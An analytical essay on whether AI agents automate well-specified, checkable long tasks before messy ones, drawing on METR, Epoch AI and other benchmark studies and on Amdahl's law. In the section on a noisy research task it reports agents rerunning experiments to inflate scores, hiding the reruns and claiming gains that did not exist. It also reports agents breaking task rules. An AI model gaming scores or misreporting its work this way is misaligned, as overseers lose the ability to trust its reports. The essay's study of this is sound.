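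The score also gives all 16 factors equal weight. A task with limited resources and a changing environment can score as high as one that nobody can grade, so the similar rates of improvement don't show that AI is improving just as fast on hard-to-check tasks.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a later analysis, used records of agents working on METR's tasks to test several explanations of why agents are much stronger at some tasks than at others. One was Greenblatt's proposal that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. The analysis found little or no support for any of the explanations, and attributes this mostly to its own methods and data. That seems right for checkability, because nearly all of METR's tasks were scored automatically, which left too few hard-to-check tasks to show how much checkability matters.

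### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

Software offers a better comparison because people can grade the same code in two ways. Automated tests can check whether it works, and a project's maintainers can decide whether they would merge it into the official version. Maintainers also care about documentation, readability and whether the change will cause trouble later.

METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) compared automated test results with manual review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. On 38% of the tasks, its code passed the tests written by the project maintainers. When researchers reviewed the passing code by hand, none of it was fit to merge as it stood. It had gaps in tests, documentation and style, and was often of low quality. The researchers estimated that a person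 would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The agent had therefore done a good deal of useful work, but a score based on tests alone would have counted these tasks as finished.

METR published a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark that uses tests to grade repairs to open-source software. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 solutions by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and said whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. This means that maintainers are inconsistent or have changed their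 standards, so even a perfect agent would not have all its solutions accepted.

METR corrected for this by counting 68% as 100%. Even so, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the share they would merge was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed. It also rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less, though METR considers this difference only suggestive.

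Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, so the study doesn't show that they were incapable of producing acceptable code. None of the models is recent. But the gap has a plausible cause that may also affect newer models. If developers train a model only to pass tests, the reward doesn't favour readable code or good documentation. Some of this is easy to fix because a program can check formatting, and another model can check whether documentation exists and matches the code. It is much harder to design a reward that reflects whether a design will cause problems in two years.

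### Judgment tasks in METR's November update

METR had begun shifting toward judgment tasks some months before Kinniment and colleagues included them in November. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, included a task called Sunlight, in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. In June, METR (2026) had found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

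In one of the November tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. This resembles real research because a useful evaluation has to measure something that matters, be neither too easy nor too hard, and resist cheating. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

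These seemingly conflicting statements are compatible if a score just above the bar means that a design is promising but not yet good enough to use, as Faisal interprets it. On that reading, METR would not use any of the designs, but the best models have come close to producing one it would use. Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar is too strong if Opus 5.5 scored even slightly above it.

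Neither account gives a score for evaluations designed by people under the same conditions, and most first proposals by human researchers also fail. An AI record of zero would mean much less if METR's staff would have accepted one in ten designs by outside experts than if they would have accepted half. The task may also measure knowledge of METR's context as much as judgment. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have, what they plan to study next and which ideas failed last year. An outsider without this knowledge could design a sound evaluation that METR has no use for. Scores for equally uninformed human designers would help to separate poor judgment from missing context.

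In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR had also used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes LMCA as a set of more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety from the nonprofit Redwood Research. The benchmark compares the scores models give these arguments with the scores experts give them.

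Experts disagree about philosophical arguments too, but disagreement alone can't explain why models fall below the human standard if that standard comes from comparing experts with one another. A model might lose marks merely for holding a different view from its graders, which lowers the highest possible score, but disagreement also lowers the human score. Suppose each expert's scores combine a judgment that all experts share with an equally large personal deviation. Any two experts' scores would then have a correlation of 0.5. A model that captured the shared judgment perfectly would have a correlation of 0.71 with each expert, so it would agree with the experts more than they agree with one another.

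The objection is stronger if the experts share a mistake, because a model that rejected a popular but bad argument would then score worse than one that repeated the common opinion. In philosophy, someone who disagrees with every expert can only try to persuade the people whose scores define the right answer, whereas in mathematics they could settle the matter with a proof that anyone can check. A test like LMCA can therefore show that a model is approaching expert opinion, but not that it has become better than the experts.

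Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI is evaluated, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, according to Newsroom America. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects performance trends on them to remain hard to establish. With only a few such tasks, one unusual task can change the overall result.

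### Progress that a pass mark hides

Models can make progress even if none has yet produced a useful design. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* says that people often judge models on hard-to-check tasks by asking for a research idea or an experiment. When the result isn't good enough, they conclude that little has changed since the previous model. If every model falls below the level they would accept, they may miss that each one comes closer.

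Suppose the quality of a model's designs is normally distributed and the bar is three standard deviations above the average. The table shows what happens to a batch of 20 designs if each new model raises the average by one standard deviation.

| Distance of the average from the bar | Designs above the bar | Chance that none of 20 is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 97% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 63% |
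| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 3% |
| At the bar | 50% | practically zero |

The second model improves on the first by as much as the third improves on the second, but most people who read 20 designs from each of the first two models would see no acceptable design from either. A graded scale, such as METR's from "clearly below" to "borderline above", would show the improvement from the first model to the second.

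Todd argues on similar grounds that when models are worse at a task, many people wrongly conclude that they are improving slowly at it. Models have improved steadily on LMCA since 2023, and if that trend continued, they would match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd reports similar results on another Redwood test, in which people grade models' comments on notes about AI alignment research. Progress on these tests is significant because no program can check whether a philosophical argument is good. Unless developers have trained models on closely similar expert ratings, the models must be applying something they learned elsewhere, whether from human writing or from practice on checkable problems.

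Some of Todd's other examples are less useful for this question because their results are easier to check than they seem. A benchmark of "research taste" asks models to design experiments that improve another model, and scores them by the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, which a program can measure. Readers in a New York Times quiz preferred AI-written text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, but choosing between two passages is quick. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. That is fast progress in a field where people expect a great deal of judgment, but it doesn't show how well models advise on matters where the right answer emerges only years later, in court.

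Todd argues more broadly that checkability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. Developers can also find ways to make slow checks faster. Instead of waiting ten years to train a model on ten-year forecasts, they can give it only information from before 2016 and ask about 2026, for which they already know the answers. But a model trained on recent text may remember what happened. To prevent that, they would have to train a model without any text from the last ten years, and it would then know nothing about the changes that matter most for the next ten.

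## Whether well-specified long tasks will be automated first

If developers can train agents fastest on work that a program can test, agents should take over a week of programming against a full set of tests before a week of research that only a specialist can judge. The argument for this order has four steps:

1. AI improves fastest on tasks whose results someone can check quickly, cheaply and correctly.
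2. The skill it gains there carries over only partly to messy work.
3. Most valuable long work is messy.
4. Agents will therefore manage week-long well-specified tasks well before messy tasks of the same length, and much of the most valuable work will come late.

The prediction that well-specified long tasks will be automated before messy ones requires only that AI improves quickly at checkable tasks and that this progress partly carries over to messy work. How much the order matters to the economy depends on the share of valuable work that is messy. The argument also assumes that well-specified tasks are checkable and self-contained. Here, "clean" describes tasks with all three properties.

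### Rebuilding a program that already exists

Copying the behaviour of an existing program is about as well specified as a long task can be. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, an agent gets a working program, its documentation and some example inputs, but no source code and no internet access. It can run the original any number of times and see the output. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the agent's own version produces exactly the same output on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools.

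One of them is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. At $100 an hour, even two weeks of an engineer's time would cost $8,000. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one for a rarely used date command, so they don't count as solutions under the strict rule. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs.

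Opus 4.7's predecessor, Opus 4.6, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Two to 17 working weeks is 7 to 57 times as long. One success doesn't establish a horizon of that length for Opus 4.7, but it suggests that a long task becomes much easier when the agent can compare its work with a correct answer at every step. A review of Kwa and colleagues' time-horizon paper argues that the most important question about any month-long task is whether such a "test oracle" exists. The reviewer expects that within five years models will succeed half of the time on month-long tasks that have one, a forecast that looks cautious after gotree.

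There are also reasons for caution about MirrorCode. The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they had memorised. The human completion times are estimates. In the LessWrong discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, someone replying on METR's behalf said that the MirrorCode tasks turned out to be less representative than those METR already had.

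### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers harder problems with an equally strict check. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs concern the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that no terms are subtracted. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent is not bounded by any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Lean can check versions of both proofs.

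Nobody can say how long this task is in METR's sense, because no person had ever completed it, but four decades of failed attempts show that it was hard. The proofs also rule out the explanation that agents fail at messy work because they can't come up with new ideas. However, the agents didn't have to find a question worth answering, since mathematicians had settled on this one long before. They also didn't need to know anything about a particular company or its customers.

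The claim that AI improves fastest where results are checkable therefore has good support, though it is hard to separate the effect of checkability from that of developers' focus on programming and mathematics. The pattern continued with the latest models. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely, but was not certain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

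### A research task with a noisy score

Some research is still hard for AI even though the results can be scored numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the training a language model receives after learning from a large body of text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used for AI, and no internet access. Their methods had to beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong existing method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO in a paper that neither model had seen.

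Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the improvements that broke the rules of the task, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported a gain.

The agents could measure how well each method worked, but the scores were not a reliable check. Each measurement required a training run, and two runs of the same method could give different scores. Both agents exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs, which makes a useless method look better. If the scores of one method vary by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that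 it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left the reruns out of its report. Lean, by contrast, rejects a false proof however many times someone submits it. A task can have a score without being checkable if measuring the score takes a lot of compute and luck can raise it, so this case is not a counterexample to the claim that checkable tasks will be automated first.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them. GPT-6 Astra, released later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it based its method on a partial reconstruction of it. It got the highest score of any model but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also report that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models from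 a year earlier would have.

### Research that only its authors could grade

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. It had six days, GPU time, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on model use. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what it wrote.

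The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though their papers did not meet their own standard for success.

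As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and kept the flawed designs. Detecting failure was less of a problem in this case than knowing what to do about it. A failed test on a program usually points to one wrong output, but a reviewer who says that the data can't support the conclusion may be asking for a different experiment, and the agents did not design one.

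R&D World lists reasons to discount the study. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Members of the research team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself. They also could not fully test Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what the model will do in frontier AI research. Still, bias among the researchers can't explain why the AI reviewers also withheld approval. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models.

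But the agents also broke explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Following these rules took no judgment, and a program could check the page limit. The agents worked for six days, which gave them time to lose track of such rules. The study therefore supports partial carry-over, since good engineering did not produce good research, but it doesn't show that messiness caused the entire shortfall.

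Agents seem to do no better when they also choose the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below the standard for a workshop, but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty and generality. The scores were not calibrated against human decisions, so they are weak evidence of the papers' quality. The study concludes that agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter.

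Comparing these studies with the proofs exaggerates the effect of messiness, because the research tests used models that were several months older. Better models may explain some of the difference between a rejected paper in July and a solved conjecture in November.

### Parity with experts, and one project in 24

Tests of professional work show an even larger contrast. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, each with a specified deliverable. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), hundreds of experts worked on it, and GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals soon after the benchmark's release. Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

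The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on whole paid projects from freelance platforms such as Upwork, across 23 sectors including architecture, video editing, jewellery design and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a client would pay for it. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard in late 2025 and 4.17%, or about one in 24, by mid-2026. The mid-2026 leader was Opus 4.6, so even a model that probably matched experts on GDPval failed the large majority of these projects.

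The benchmarks differ in several ways. A whole project usually has more parts than a single deliverable, and an agent with a 50% chance of getting each of five parts right would complete only about 3% of projects, however well specified they were. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, similarly told Dunham that agents can do parts of the projects but can't reliably do them from end to end.

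The standards differ too. Parity means a model's work is about as good as an expert's on average, so many of its results may still be unusable. The index counts only work that a client would accept. Freelance projects also involve drawings, video and 3D models, and agents have had less success with these than with text and code.

Vague instructions explain less of the low score than one might expect. Sehwag's example of a failure is a window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions. A client could specify the dimensions exactly and check them with a ruler. On this benchmark, agents did comparatively well on logos, even though a logo's quality can't be specified exactly, and evaluators sometimes preferred their logos to a human's.

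### Clear and open-ended tasks in one office

Comparisons inside a single organisation avoid some of these problems. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

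The remaining 35% mattered. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then reported this as an important finding about the models. All the results would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for employees.

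Similarly, Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, and that people disagree about why. METR's tasks are also easier, so the gap can't be attributed to checkability alone.

The best evidence on the other side comes from ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays in which an agent's responsibilities change and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If a day counts as a nine-hour messy task, the best model's horizon for such work is already more than nine hours, and a horizon of a 40-hour week on clean tasks is less than five times as long. However,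 a workday may consist of many short jobs, and a simulation is less messy than a real office because its designers must decide in advance what counts as success.

### How much valuable work is messy

The claim that most valuable long work is messy has the least direct evidence. Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of long jobs and recorded how many came with complete instructions and a good test. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a research paper is far messier than METR's tasks, but research is an extreme case.

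Epoch AI points out that AI's economic effects remained muted after models had matched experts on GDPval, and suggests that benchmarks cover mostly clean tasks because those are easy to grade. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effects. A firm that takes two years to change its procedures will show little effect from a model released last month, even if the firm's tasks are clean.

MirrorCode gives a better reason to think that well-specified long tasks are scarce. Its specifications are complete because somebody has already written each program. Few companies need a second copy of software they own, though some would pay to move an old system to a modern programming language. For new software, deciding exactly what the program should do is a large part of the work, and people have often done much of it by the time a complete specification and reliable tests exist.

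Even so, some clean long work is very valuable, such as finding security flaws and making software run faster. Firms would want much more of both if the price fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds. The claim is therefore plausible for the long jobs people do today, but less certain for the work firms will order once agents make clean tasks cheap.

### How long the delay would be

The size of the delay depends on two numbers: how much shorter the messy horizon is now, and how fast each horizon grows. Let the clean horizon be $r$ times the messy one. If both double every $D$ months, messy work reaches any given length later by

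$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 r$$

With $r = 16$ and $D = 3.6$ months, the messy horizon needs four doublings, or 14.4 months, to reach the clean horizon's current level. The factor of 16 is only an illustration, but outsiders were 5 to 18 times slower than insiders on METR's own code. A factor of 4 would mean a delay of about seven months, and a factor of 64 about 22 months. If $r$ were off by a factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered for METR's horizons, the delay would change by a little over four months.

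The delay is longer if messy work also improves more slowly. Let the clean horizon start at $h$ and double every $D_c$ months, while the messy horizon starts at $h/r$ and doubles every $D_m$ months. For tasks of length $L$, the delay is then

$$D_m \log_2 r + (D_m - D_c)\log_2\frac{L}{h}$$

If the messy horizon doubles only every 7.2 months, the ratio of the clean horizon to the messy one also doubles every 7.2 months, and messy tasks lag further behind clean ones as tasks get longer. The table shows the time until agents succeed on half of the tasks of each length, starting from a clean horizon of one 40-hour week and a messy horizon of 2.5 hours. It counts 50 working weeks in a year.

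| Length of task | Clean | Messy, doubling every 3.6 months | Messy, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | now | 14 months | 29 months |
| Four weeks | 7 months | 22 months | 43 months |
| One year | 20 months | 35 months | 69 months |

Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and it is now close to 110 days. The slower case fits a scenario in which all of that acceleration came from training on automatic tests and none of it carried over to messy work. The horizon for messy work would then still be doubling about every seven months, the old pace.

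Several observations suggest similar growth rates instead. Success rose about equally fast on METR's less messy and messier tasks, although the data end in early 2025 and include no very messy tasks. Epoch AI cites time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, that were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but grew at about the same rate. A large gap can therefore stay constant, though many computer tasks are easy to check. On METR's evaluation-design task, models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, which is hard to reconcile with very slow progress on judgment.

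There is also evidence that the gap is widening. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The share of code that maintainers would merge seemed to rise more slowly than the share that passed tests.

The Remote Labor Index can't settle the matter. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues says the index has 240 projects, which would mean the rise from 2.5% to 4.17% was from six projects to ten. A few lucky or unlucky results could double that growth or erase it. The mid-2026 score is also for Opus 4.6, which had been out since early February.

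The evidence slightly favours a constant ratio, at least for work that is only moderately messy. The acceleration probably carried over only in part. If the horizon for messy tasks doubles every four to five months, a starting ratio of 16 gives a delay of 16 to 20 months for week-long tasks. For work whose quality takes years to show, there is too little data to choose between the columns.

### Ways to make messy work cleaner

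These calculations treat each task as fixed and estimate when an agent can do all of it alone. People could instead divide a messy task and give an agent the well-specified parts. Epoch AI's essay describes using Claude Code in February to rebuild the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The result worked, but many of its predictions differed from the official version's. If someone had recorded the official predictions for a thousand settings and told the agent to match them, most of the job would have resembled a MirrorCode task.

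The same author also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about a forecasting survey, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, until the author preferred to start from scratch. Splitting a task works well when correct parts add up to a correct whole, but badly when quality depends on how the parts fit together, as in an essay or the design of a large system. Someone also has to decide how to divide the work, which may take most of the judgment the task required.

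Firms can also change their procedures to suit agents. The essay's third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. This takes a person about two hours, partly because footnotes don't copy over. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text, then invented footnotes and put them in the wrong format. If the staff wrote articles in a plain text format, a short script could publish them in both places without an agent, though there would still be no quick test of whether an article was worth writing. A forecast based on today's list of tasks would miss automation that depends on changing the procedure.

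The author's forecasts suggest how much these differences might matter. The author gave even odds that AI would rebuild such an interface by late 2027, publish an article by mid-2028, and write one to the author's liking by late 2028 or early 2029. The author found the article easier to produce than the interface, yet expected AI to take about a year longer to manage it, in part because good writing is hard to measure. That gap is close to the 14-month delay, although it is one person's guess. The publishing task is well-specified, but the author still expected AI to manage it later than the interface, so unfamiliar tools can delay a task as much as vague goals can.

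General ability may carry over to messy work more than the research tests suggest. An agent that can find a new route to a theorem can, to some degree, plan and abandon dead ends, and those skills are useful in messy work too. Fable 5.2's results on ORGWorld and models' steady progress at rating philosophical arguments both fit this view. If carry-over grows with ability, the ratio could shrink, and the delay would be shorter than in either column of the table.

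Agents have also taken over some short messy tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is consistent with the argument, which compares tasks of equal length. With a ratio of 16, agents reach 2.5-hour messy tasks at the same time as 40-hour clean ones. A manager who watched only short tasks or only long projects could therefore misjudge how much messiness limits AI.

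### Results that would count against each side

The fairest test would give the same agents clean and messy tasks from one field, and time humans on both to show that the tasks are equally long. The claim that clean tasks will be automated first would be wrong if agents did about as well on week-long messy tasks as on week-long clean ones, with neither score near the maximum. The claim would also be in doubt if agents completed half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index while still failing most of MirrorCode's largest programs.

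The opposing view, that general ability will soon close the gap, would be wrong if the ratio of the clean horizon to the messy one kept growing. On the table's assumptions, the clean horizon should reach 16 weeks in early 2028. The messy horizon should by then be about a week if it doubles as often as the clean one, but only ten hours if it doubles half as often. That difference would be detectable even with a good deal of measurement error. If the messy horizon were several weeks long by then, the gap would be closing.

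Repeats of the research tests should provide evidence sooner. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Owen and Bye also intend to expand and repeat their test. If authors began to accept the agents' papers while agents still struggled with the largest programming tasks, judgment would look like less of an obstacle than it does now. If authors kept rejecting the papers while agents produced ever longer proofs and programs, that would favour the slower column. But better measurements won't come easily. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

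Testing whether most valuable long work is messy requires a survey of workplaces, since no benchmark can do it. Researchers could sample long projects in many firms and record, before work begins, whether each project already has an adequate specification and test. If projects with both accounted for most of the hours that firms pay for, agents could take over much of the economy's long work without first becoming good at messy work.

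## How much a small remaining human share slows the whole

Suppose an engineer needs 400 hours to replace a billing system, with 360 spent on programming and 40 on deciding what the new system should do and judging the result. If agents take over the programming and do it a hundred times as fast, it takes 3.6 hours. People still do the other 40 hours of work, so the project takes 43.6 hours and goes about nine times as fast as before. Even if the programming took no time, the project would go only ten times as fast.

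### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which can share out only part of a calculation. Let $a$ be the share of the original time that goes on work a tool can speed up, and let $s$ be how many times faster the tool makes that work. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes $1-a$ for the part that hasn't changed and $a/s$ for the rest. The gain is the old time divided by the new:

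$$G = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

As $s$ grows, $a/s$ shrinks towards zero and $G$ approaches $1/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.9$, the gain can never pass 10. It is 9.2 when $s = 100$, and making the agents ten times faster raises it only to 9.9. Halving the human share to 0.05 would double the limit to 20.

The formula also gives an exact measure of how much of a bottleneck a step is: the proportional improvement in the total divided by the small proportional improvement in the step that caused it. Here that ratio equals the step's share of the total time. Human work takes 10% of the time at first, so doing it 1% faster makes the whole project only 0.1% faster. Once agents do the programming, human work takes 92% of the time, and the same improvement makes the project 0.9% faster. In general, the human share of the time is $(1-a)G$, so a step that matters little early in automation can become the main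 constraint later. In this example, the share is 20% when the project goes twice as fast as it used to and 50% when it goes five times as fast.

### How firms can escape the ceiling

Amdahl's law assumes that people must still do the same 40 hours of work, that the steps can't overlap, and that nobody reorganises the project, but any of these assumptions could be false.

If agents learn to do half of the deciding and judging at the same hundredfold speed, the overall speedup rises from 9-fold to 17-fold. There is some experimental evidence that better models reduce the human hours. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the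 others' eight-hour results. But the goal was clear and the result was easy to measure, so the pilot gives little information about the hours people spend choosing goals. The human share can also grow if faster agents produce more work for people to read.

Working in parallel helps in a more limited way. If five people split the 40 hours evenly and work at the same time, the project takes 11.6 hours and goes 34 times as fast, but it still uses 40 hours of human work. A firm with a fixed number of qualified people could therefore finish at most ten times as many projects as before, even if it ran many side by side so that nobody ever waited for an agent.

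Reorganising can remove some of the human work. Suppose reviewing code changes takes 30 of the 40 hours, and the firm starts reviewing only one change in ten. Thirteen human hours remain and the gain is 24, but nobody reads the other changes.

A firm might also use the speed to do more instead of finishing sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers tend to run bigger calculations. In the original 400 hours, a person could spend 40 hours on decisions and agents could do the equivalent of 36,000 hours of programming, which is 90 times as much total work as before. Most of that extra code might be worthless without more decisions about what to build. The true gain could be closer to 9 times or 90 times, depending on how well extra programming can make up for limited human judgment.

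### Weak links and substitutes

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to the other. The elasticity is near zero for bicycle frames and wheels, since a cheaper frame is no reason to buy fewer wheels per bicycle. It is well above one for two brands of flour. A standard production function for automatable work $X$ and human work $H$ is

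$$Y = \Big[a^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a)^{1/\sigma} H^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\Big]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Suppose people can move their time freely between the two kinds of work, and a tool makes $X$ go $s$ times as fast. If they divide their time in the best way before and after, output rises by a factor of

$$G = \big[(1-a) + a\,s^{\sigma-1}\big]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

At $\sigma = 0$ this is Amdahl's law, and at $\sigma = 2$ it gives Gustafson's 90. At $\sigma = 1$, the Cobb-Douglas case in economics, the gain is $s^a$. The table shows the gain when agents do the automatable part a hundred times as fast, and the ceiling if they did it instantly.

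| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Gain, human share 10% | Ceiling | Gain, human share 50% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 9 | 10 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 100 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 42 | about 2,150 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 63 | none | 10 | none |
| 2 | 90 | none | 51 | none |

The gain has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below one, but the ceiling may be too high to matter much. With a human share of 10%, increasing the elasticity from zero to 0.5 triples the gain and raises the ceiling tenfold. The human share alone is therefore not enough to predict how much people slow the work.

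Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a function of this kind to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When the elasticity is below one, growth still depends on the essential tasks that are hard to improve, even as machines take over more and more of the others. Automated goods become cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as happened with food when farming was mechanised. In a 2011 paper on why some countries stay poor, Charles Jones called essential inputs that hold back production "weak links". For example, a textile factory with good machines and trained workers produces little if the electricity keeps failing.

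Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is about quality instead of quantity. Kremer named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In simplified form, a product that would be worth $B$ if every step went right has an expected value of

$$B \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that step $i$ goes right. With ten steps at 90% each, the product is sound 35% of the time. If agents raise nine of them to 99.9% and a person still does the tenth at 90%, it is sound 89% of the time, and nearly all the remaining failures come from the person's step. Improving that step also becomes more valuable. Raising it from 90% to 95% would have added 1.9 percentage points before the agents arrived and adds 5 afterwards, so a firm has more reason than before to put its best people there.

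Doing more of the other steps can't make up for one bad part in a product, unless the work can be checked. In that case, a firm can make many versions and keep one that passes.

### What METR found at Anthropic

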